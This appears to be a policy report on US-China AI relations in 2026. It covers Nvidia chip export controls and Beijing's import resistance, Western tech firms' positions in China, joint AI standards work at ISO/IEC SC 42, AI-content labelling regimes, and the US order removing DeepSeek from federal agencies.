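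#### Chinese discouragement

China began turning away Nvidia's chips before Trump approved the H200. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied building any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In September the CAC reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

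The H200 met the same resistance. Each purchase needs approval from the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Regulators also wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Washington approved about ten chip buyers, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, put each buyer's allowance at 75,000 chips, while Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, put it at up to 100,000.

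| H200 chips in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Washington's ceiling for all buyers | 750,000 to 1 million |
| Beijing's likely ceiling, as reported in July | Fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Delivered to the mainland by early November | About 10,000 each to several large companies, plus small indirect shipments |

Chinese companies wanted more chips than they received. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The Chinese government was holding back imports, so Bessent's explanation for the low orders, that Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, is incomplete.

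In a July 2026 briefing on the Sinica Podcast, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interpreted Beijing's hard line on Nvidia as long-term strategy. In her view, Beijing cares more about who supplies the developing world's AI in ten years than about having the best model this year. The reported instruction to use Nvidia's H200s only for training models, and Chinese processors for running them, fits that reading because it would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market for the work they can already do.

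#### The summits and the November rule

The 2026 summits did little to release the chips. According to Stan, the US trade representative said that export controls had not come up in Beijing in May. ByteDance and Tencent received the first substantial deliveries in August, between the May and September summits, but Chinese customs was still blocking most of the licensed chips in mid-September. The stockpile was still in Hong Kong six weeks after the Washington summit.

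On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department closed a gap in its own controls. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's newest chips, but they could rent them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
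- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.
- Exporters need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient has American headquarters or an American parent.

The threshold for "significant" is low. The department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit of 12 million. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to serve customers, but not enough for a large training run.

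The department's export-control bureau wrote the rule with the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so Beijing deals with the same officials on both chips and AI safety.

Nvidia stopped shipping H200s at almost the same time. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the previous week, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents it as Nvidia's choice to stop testing Washington's patience. That may partly explain it, but Nvidia also had little reason to add to the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said only that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's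 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

#### Revenue and market share

Nvidia's revenue from China grew for two years under the controls, while China's share of its total sales fell. The annual figures below cover all products and include Hong Kong. The last row includes only licensed H200-generation chips, so it understates the total.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
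|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

China's share of NVIDIA's revenue fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew quickly. The company reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, double the figure a year earlier.

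Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen much further. Huang told investors that it had gone from 95 percent to zero. That was a slight exaggeration once the August deliveries began, but H200 sales in China may soon be zero. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China.

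Nvidia could still sell a lot of weaker hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That is twice Nvidia's Chinese revenue in its 2025 financial year. But these are only orders, and Beijing stopped purchases of a similar card in 2025.

### Apple

Apple sells its phones directly in China but depends on a Chinese company for part of their AI. In the year to September 2025, its revenue from Greater China was about $64 billion, roughly 15 percent of its total.

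After the CAC's approval in July 2026, Apple still needed permission from the industry ministry to connect iPhones to Alibaba's models. The ministry granted it by mid-October, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Developers could test the features from 4 November.

In China, Alibaba's Qwen does roughly what ChatGPT has done in Apple's software elsewhere. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, can pass a question to Qwen, which can also write text or identify an object in front of the camera. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that the phone will ask permission before it sends Qwen a question, document or image, and that Alibaba promised not to train its models on them. Apple's own software handles other tasks, such as translating calls and summarising emails.

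The Chinese version lacks the more advanced Siri that Apple unveiled in 2026, as 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) notes. Apple had said in January that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini, which is not registered in China. That may explain the omission.

None of this had reached ordinary users by early December. Apple sent developers the third beta of iOS 27.3 on 1 December and planned the public release for later that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

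### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft has sold its Azure cloud in mainland China since 2014 through 21Vianet, a Chinese company that operates the data centres and signs the contracts. Amazon has similar arrangements with two Chinese companies, Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. These partnerships satisfy China's licensing rules, but they separate the Chinese cloud from the global one, so new products arrive late or not at all.

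The most important products missing from the mainland version of Azure are OpenAI's models. When OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its own service in July 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use the models through Azure data centres outside the mainland. Chinese customers can therefore sometimes buy a company's product through a reseller even when the company itself refuses to serve China.

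Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, matters more for AI than the company's sales in China. In 2015 its researchers developed residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Most large models still use the design in some form. Former staff hold senior positions across Chinese AI, including Ya-Qin Zhang, the Tsinghua scientist who advised on the *International AI Safety Report*.

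Microsoft has kept its research laboratory in China but restricted its work. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that researchers there could not work on quantum computing, facial recognition or synthetic media, and that Microsoft had left them out of the small teams with early access to GPT-4. A few months later, Microsoft offered several hundred AI and cloud employees in China the chance to move abroad. China provided only about 1.5 percent of Microsoft's revenue in 2024, so the company could afford to leave. Its president, Brad Smith, has defended the laboratory as a way to learn from Chinese science.

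In July 2025, Amazon closed the AI laboratory it had opened in Shanghai seven years earlier, though no law in either country required it to. One of the laboratory's scientists attributed the decision to strategic adjustments amid tension between the United States and China. Amazon was also cutting jobs in its cloud business at the time, so politics may not have been the only reason.

### Tesla

Tesla's driving software learns from video that customers' cars record. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that China would not let Tesla send its Chinese video abroad for training, and that the American government would not let Tesla do the training in China. Tesla instead used publicly available online videos of Chinese streets.

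Tesla began offering assisted driving on Chinese city streets in February 2025. The driver must still supervise the car. Tesla soon removed "Full Self-Driving" from the product's Chinese name, and in November Musk said it had only partial approval from the authorities.

In August 2025 Tesla announced that the voice assistant in its Chinese cars would use DeepSeek for conversation and ByteDance's Doubao for commands such as setting the temperature. American Teslas use Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

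### Which government sets which limit

Both the US and Chinese governments limit which chips Nvidia can sell in China. Most of the H200s would still be waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's import approval even if Washington let every Chinese company buy them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are blocked by Washington, so it could not sell them in China even if Beijing approved every import.

| Company | Available in China | Latest evidence | Missing | Source of the limit |
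|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Weaker graphics cards; H200s already delivered | November 2026 | Blackwell chips; further H200s | Washington for Blackwell; mainly Beijing for the H200 |
| Apple | Phones; AI features in testing | December 2026 | The advanced Siri; ChatGPT | Beijing, and OpenAI's own terms |
| Microsoft | Azure through 21Vianet; a Beijing laboratory | 2025 | OpenAI's models on the mainland cloud | Beijing for the cloud; Microsoft for the laboratory's research |
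| Amazon | Cloud services through two partners | 2025 | The Shanghai laboratory | Beijing for the cloud; Amazon for the laboratory |
| Tesla | Cars; assisted driving; an assistant on Chinese models | 2025 | Grok; training on local video | Both for training; Beijing for the assistant |

Washington mostly restricts what would help Chinese developers build stronger models, such as the best chips and large amounts of rented computing power. Beijing restricts what reaches the public and what data leaves the country. It has also begun to restrict foreign hardware that its industry would come to depend on. This protects Chinese chipmakers, whereas the rules on chatbots are not clearly meant to protect Chinese companies.

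Companies decide for themselves whether to keep their laboratories in China. They face political pressure but no legal order. Even if relations between the governments improved, a closed laboratory would probably not reopen, because its researchers would have found other jobs.

### Commercial dependence and conflict

People have long argued that trade restrains conflict because companies with sales to lose press their governments to keep the peace. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that trade can also encourage conflict, because a government that controls something others cannot easily replace can cut off their access or threaten to.

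The two claims are compatible because, as the economist Albert Hirschman explained in 1945, dependence restrains the side that would lose more from a break and gives the other side leverage. It is unclear how long that leverage lasts once the more dependent side notices it.

Nvidia's experience offers only limited support for the first argument. The decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Huang, so commercial interest softened American policy for a time. But Washington issued the November rule even though it threatened far more revenue than was at stake with the H200. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. At the latest quarter's rate, that would be 10 to 14 percent of the total. Kress expected no harm to overall revenue because demand elsewhere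 was strong, which made the rule easier for the company to bear and for the government to impose.

Chip sales gave the United States leverage over China, but that leverage has been shrinking. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States aimed to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly found the remark insulting, and within weeks they were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. Beijing has since accepted a shortage of computing power to avoid being dependent, even though this has hurt its own companies considerably. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

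China has leverage too, particularly over Apple, which both sells and manufactures there. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was delaying Apple's AI features because of the trade war. If so, Beijing was using a safety and content review as a bargaining tool. But the evidence is thin, because the CAC eventually approved Apple on the same day as its Chinese rivals, and no published summit result mentions the approval.

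Dependence has restrained China and the United States most effectively where each could badly hurt the other. In the autumn of 2025, Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of companies already on it, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. They have since extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, Ng reported.

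That truce did not prevent the chip rule in November. It seems to restrain only the measures that each government expects the other to retaliate against. Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) helps explain the difference. It argues that trade keeps the peace only while governments expect it to continue. Neither government now expects China to rely on American AI chips for long, so neither has much reason to hold back to preserve that trade.

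Commercial ties are also a weak basis for an AI safety agreement. Apple, Nvidia and Tesla have the most to lose in China and so have good reasons to lobby for calm relations, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which lead in frontier models, have no mainland business to protect.

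## Technical standards when the two markets are separate

Chinese and Western experts still write AI standards together, although the leading American models are not on sale in China. China, the United States and Europe have each adopted at least one of these standards almost word for word. But the shared standards mostly cover vocabulary, measurement and company procedures. They do not define when a model is too dangerous to release, and no Western government is known to accept a Chinese safety test of an AI model in place of its own.

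### How a committee makes a standard

Most of the joint work takes place in a committee called SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, the information technology committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each participating country's national standards body has one vote. Experts from companies, universities and government agencies write the drafts.

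SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. The organisation has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct the faults it finds. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) recorded the first three steps in the table, and China's national standards library lists the start of the Chinese adoption project.

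| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | SC 42 sets up an advisory group on a management standard |
| April 2020 | It approves a study justifying the project |
| October 2020 | It approves the project plan |
| 30 December 2022 | China opens a project to adopt the text, which is still a draft |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard |
| 2024 | The United States adopts it |
| 28 November 2024 | China adopts it |
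| 13 March 2026 | The European standards bodies adopt it |

National bodies have three months to vote on a draft before publication. According to ISO, the draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. SC 42 had between 40 and 45 participating members in 2024, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), so a draft needed 27 to 30 approvals. China and the United States could not have blocked a widely supported draft even by voting together.

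National adoption changed ISO/IEC 42001 very little. The Chinese version, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), has a shorter title and minimal editorial changes. The American version is identical to the original, according to ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024). The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) is also unmodified. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to adopt the European edition as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

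In China, "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one, which companies are not obliged to follow. A voluntary standard gains force when a customer requires it in a contract, an auditor certifies companies against it, or a law refers to it.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows a matching European standard that the European Commission has accepted for the purpose. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards committees to write standards on ten subjects. SESEC (2025) describes the resulting standards as close to mandatory, since they support a law. For quality management, the European committee drafted a separate standard to fill this role instead of using ISO/IEC 42001.

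ISO/IEC 42001 would also do little to control dangerous models. It prescribes a process but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could follow the process and still release a model that helped people attack power grids. The standard also took more than four years to produce. At that pace, a threshold for dangerous capabilities would be several generations of models out of date by the time it was published.

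### Where Chinese and Western experts meet

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. By 2024 it had more than 800 experts and 65 national bodies, including observers. The United States runs its secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, will chair it until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

China holds few of the formal posts on SC 42, the ISO/IEC JTC 1 committee on artificial intelligence. In November 2024 JTC 1 listed 17 officer positions for the committee. Americans held three, Irish officers held two, and the only Chinese officer was Ning Sun, who led the working group on computational methods. When SC 42 reappointed the editors of 11 projects in October 2020, one editor was Chinese.

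These figures count posts and do not measure influence or attendance. China wants a larger role in international standards work. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) translates official Chinese plans for domestic and international work, which set a target for China to help write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026.

The same people appear to carry work between the international and Chinese committees. The main drafters of China's version of ISO/IEC 42001 include Sun Ning and Ma Wanzhong. Both names, written given name first, also appear in SC 42's records, one as the working group's leader and the other as a project editor.

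Chinese and Western companies also meet at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. Its members are governments, but companies can join its technical work. Chinese companies have been especially active there. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed a new design for the internet's basic protocols, but Western governments and engineers opposed it.

### Where they work apart

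Three other bodies write much of the detail that developers actually follow:

| Body | Who writes the documents | Force |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, China | Chinese agencies, institutes and companies, with some foreign companies | Regulators use some of them in registration and enforcement |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Europe | Experts sent by European national standards bodies | Can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act |
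| NIST, United States | Government staff, after public consultation | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |

TC260 created a working group for AI safety in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from four Chinese government institutes, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Before that, a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing did most of TC260's work on AI safety.

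SC 42 connects these bodies indirectly. It has a group for cooperation with the European committee, JTC 21, and ISO and its European counterpart have an agreement on sharing work. China has no vote in JTC 21, but the European management standard came from SC 42, where China does vote. NIST has published a document matching its voluntary risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use much of the same paperwork for both.

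### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose China and the United States wanted a common test of whether a model can break into computers. They could agree on four things:

- **Vocabulary.** Both use "successful attack" to mean that the model gains control of a machine without permission.
- **Test method.** Each model gets the same 100 machines, the same tools and eight hours.
- **Threshold.** A developer must not release a model that breaks into more than five.
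- **Recognition.** Washington accepts the result from a laboratory in Shanghai, and Beijing accepts one from Maryland.

Two governments can agree on a test without agreeing on what counts as passing it. For example, they might disagree about whether five successful attacks are too many. Even if they agree on the threshold, they might distrust each other's laboratories.

| Kind of agreement | Between China and the West in December 2026 |
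|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Exists for general AI terms, but not for much of the language of catastrophic risk |
| Test methods | Exist for some ordinary measures of performance and reliability, but not for dangerous capabilities |
| Thresholds | None for dangerous models |
| Recognition of test results | None known for the safety of AI models |

The common vocabulary is an achievement. Thirty-five countries voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 22989, which defines basic AI concepts, according to ANSI's *Speaking the same AI language starts with standardization* (2022). China's management standard refers directly to these definitions. The definitions do not settle harder questions, such as the double meaning of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

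Work on test methods is less advanced. ISO lists a draft on measuring performance at tasks such as classification and recommendation. SC 42 has published methods for assessing how robust neural networks are, and a framework for keeping automated systems controllable. In 2024 its experts were discussing a standard for red-teaming language models. None of these gives laboratories a common procedure for testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

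In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark. But its first results that year dealt with AI agents on phones and other devices. Foreign experts cannot compare results for the newly added risks because nobody has published them.

At his group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for China to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, much as its 2025 action plan had suggested. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for the year, which did not include such recognition.

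Other industries show that China and the West can recognize each other's test results and certificates. Both China and the United States belong to an international scheme in which a laboratory's report on an electrical appliance can support certification in another member country. Their accreditation bodies also belong to an international arrangement for accepting management-system certificates. Such an arrangement could make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate useful in both countries, but the certificate covers a company's procedures, not what its models can do.

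The record on computer security is less encouraging. The United States and many of its allies recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement, but China does not belong to it. Testing a frontier model is more like testing computer security than testing a kettle, because the result may reveal a weakness in the model or a capability that could be used as a weapon.

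### Labels for AI-generated content

Labelling is a useful case because China, Europe and a mostly Western group of companies are all trying to help people recognise content made by AI, but have chosen different methods.

#### China's mandatory standard

China's labelling rules and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require two labels, one of which is explicit, meaning that people can see or hear it. Label text on an image must be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shorter side, so a 1,000 by 1,500 pixel image needs characters at least 50 pixels tall. A video must open with a label that lasts at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

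An implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information saved with the content. It records that AI made the content, identifies the provider and gives the item a reference number. The rules encourage but do not require invisible watermarks.

Social media platforms must check for these metadata when a user uploads a file. If they find them, they label the post as AI-generated. If the metadata are missing but the user declares that AI made the content, the label says it may be AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. The platform then adds its own information to the metadata.

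#### C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Its voluntary specification lets a camera, an editing program or an AI generator attach to a file a signed record of its origin and edits.

The software calculates a fingerprint of the file, then signs the fingerprint and the record with a cryptographic key. If somebody changes the file without adding a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches, and a viewer can see that the record is unreliable. China's metadata standard makes this kind of protection optional.

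C2PA can therefore support the claim that a photograph is genuine, which the Chinese labels are not designed to do. The signature proves only that a particular key signed the picture, not that the picture is truthful. Both kinds of metadata are lost in a screenshot.

#### The EU's rules

The AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output so that software can detect it. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. People who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

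The law does not prescribe a format, so a company could use C2PA, but that alone may not be enough. In December 2025 the first draft of a European code of practice called for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither works in every case.

#### One product in two markets

Consider a company that sells the same image generator in Shanghai and Berlin.

| Task | Shanghai | Berlin | Shared work |
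|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | On every image, unless the user accepts responsibility for labelling it | Disclosure of deepfakes by the person or company using the generator | Little |
| Hidden label | Metadata in the Chinese format | A robust machine-readable mark, such as C2PA with a watermark | Both can go in one file |
| Approval before launch | Registration with the CAC, including its content test | No equivalent approval for an ordinary image generator | None |
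| Training data | Information for officials | A public summary, if the model counts as general-purpose | Some records |
| Management certificate | Optional, under GB/T 45081 | Optional, under EN ISO/IEC 42001 | Nearly all |

The company can put both hidden labels in one file if it writes the Chinese metadata first and adds the C2PA signature last, because a file changed after signing no longer matches its fingerprint. Chinese rules require platforms to add their own metadata to uploaded images, so the C2PA check will fail after an upload to a Chinese platform unless the platform also signs a new record.

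An image made only for the Chinese market carries metadata that identify it as AI-generated, but a European platform that reads only C2PA will miss them. Software could translate between the two formats, since both are public, so the lack of agreement on labels is fairly easy to fix. The CAC's content test has no such technical fix, because it enforces political rules that European governments do not share.

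### Whether absent companies make agreement harder

Every difference between the two markets' standards adds to the costs of a company that sells in both, so the company has a reason to press for a single standard. It also knows both sets of regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they bear no extra cost when a Chinese standard differs from an American one. If this argument is right, their absence removes two of the best-informed advocates of common tests.

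#### The WAPI dispute

A dispute over wireless networks gives the argument some support. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there must use a Chinese security standard, WAPI, instead of the one in ordinary Wi-Fi. Foreign manufacturers would have had to work with selected Chinese companies to obtain the encryption method.

Intel, which sold wireless chips in China, said it would not meet the deadline. American cabinet members took up the complaint, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. Because foreign companies stood to lose sales, they had a reason to object and their government had a reason to help them.

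Western firms' presence in the Chinese market did not produce a single standard. China submitted WAPI, its wireless security standard, to ISO and IEC, but their members chose a rival in 2006. Chinese regulators later approved Wi-Fi phones on condition that they also supported WAPI. The first iPhones officially sold in China, in 2009, had no Wi-Fi, and Apple added both Wi-Fi and WAPI the next year. Apple had a reason to support both standards because it sold in both markets, but it did not have the power to merge them.

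Labelling has followed a similar course. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance developed for foreign markets, began reading C2PA records in 2024, while ByteDance's Chinese app, Douyin, has to follow the Chinese standard. ByteDance had more reason than most companies to want a common label, but its presence in both markets did not create one.

#### Agreement without a shared market

Companies also meet in standards committees. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, finished its AI management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, while OpenAI and Anthropic were absent from the Chinese market. China and the United States both adopted the standard.

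A company's technology can become a standard in China even if the company does not sell there. Anthropic, which refuses Chinese customers, created the Model Context Protocol to let AI models connect to outside tools and data. According to AI Safety in China, Chinese experts are drafting an industry standard for the protocol's security. DeepSeek and Moonshot also designed their programming interfaces to work with software written for OpenAI's, so that developers could switch easily. They could do this without OpenAI selling in China because its interface was already public and popular.

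Governments can agree on technical methods for a technology they don't trade with each other. From 1976, American, Soviet and other experts met in Geneva to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear tests. They later ran large trials of the system together. The US-China dialogue on AI could develop methods for testing AI systems in the same way.

#### Access to the committees

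Export controls can interfere with standards work more directly than a company's absence from a market does. After the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technology with Huawei's engineers in standards meetings, and some held back. Because the problem came from the law, the government could fix it without reopening the market. The Commerce Department changed the rule in 2020 to allow such discussions, and later extended the permission to other listed organisations.

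Doing business in China can still help a foreign company get a seat on a Chinese standards committee. In 2016, TC260 admitted Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM, which all had large operations in the country, to its working groups. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable presence in China. This may matter for standards on testing for dangerous capabilities, because those two companies have much more experience with such tests than most of the firms that sell in China.

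Western AI firms' absence from China therefore probably does little harm to work on vocabulary and general methods, where SC 42 is already active. It could do more harm to work on frontier tests. But no leading American AI developer has yet entered the Chinese market and brought the two countries' safety tests closer together. Commercial pressure might not help safety anyway, because a company selling in both countries wants a single inexpensive test, which need not be strict.

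The argument about incentives now applies better to Chinese developers. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai want foreign customers, so they gain more from international standards than an American company that has given up on the Chinese market does.

### Standards set by use

A technology can also become a standard because so many people use it that others have to make their products compatible with it. The Model Context Protocol spread this way, and Chinese open-weight models might too.

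Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Developers have built more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Just Security concludes that the world is increasingly building the standards and architecture of AI on Chinese models.

The figures do not establish that much. Just Security concedes that downloads do not by themselves become products or revenue. One developer may download a model many times, and many derivatives may have no users. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) sensibly recommends that governments examine how people deploy these models before choosing a policy.

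#### The comparison with Huawei

*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the spread of Chinese models to Huawei's earlier success in telecommunications. China lent developing countries money to buy Huawei's network equipment, which was then expensive to replace. Congress has had to provide almost $5 billion to remove Chinese equipment from American networks, and the work is still unfinished.

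The models themselves are much easier to replace. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Southeast Asian developers have deliberately built regional models on both Chinese and American ones. Sharma therefore thinks no model is a standard yet.

She is concerned about the products and services used with the model. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released its latest model in the spring of 2026, chips from eight Chinese companies could run it on the first day. A ministry that adopts the model might then choose Chinese chips, a Chinese cloud and Chinese training courses because they work well together. Switching to another model later could mean replacing all of these too.

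Governments could plausibly buy Chinese AI models and chips as a package, but this has not yet happened on a large scale. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The episode shows that the Chinese package exists and that Washington can still deter a government from buying it.

Two developments would be better evidence of a Chinese standard than more downloads. One would be foreign chipmakers adopting DeepSeek's number format because customers demanded it. The other would be Southeast Asian developers giving up American base models because their tools worked only with Chinese ones.

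### The order to remove DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US government published an order that could limit this spread in one part of the American market. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. The order does not name Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, and it does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Chinese state media described the order more broadly, as covering AI from Chinese companies in general.

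Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July, almost three months before publication. The order exempts national security systems, though Sharma notes that Congress had already ordered DeepSeek's models out of Pentagon systems in December 2025. Civilian agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, before the public knew about the order.

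The department is mainly concerned that an official might type something sensitive into DeepSeek's app. The app's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to obtain information. This is a good reason to ban the app from government computers, but it does not apply to a copy of the model that an agency runs on its own machines, because the copy need not send anything to China.

The order also covers those copies and other companies' products built on DeepSeek. The reason that applies to them is the department's warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is possible, but according to Bot Mutiny, the order cites flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate from the model weights.

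The rule on other companies' products could have the widest effect. A software supplier must now know whether any model in its product is derived from one of DeepSeek's, which is hard to establish when developers adapt and rename models. The separation of the markets therefore makes a standard way to record what each model was derived from more useful to suppliers.

The order also limits what common safety standards could achieve. It excludes DeepSeek because of the company's location and the risks the department associates with it, not because its model failed an agreed test. A good test result from a Chinese or even an American laboratory would not automatically lift the exclusion, so DeepSeek has less to gain in this market from meeting American standards.

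China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory but urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Officials could use that dialogue to agree on how to search open-weight models for hidden malicious behaviour. Since the weights are public, neither government would have to rely on the other's results.
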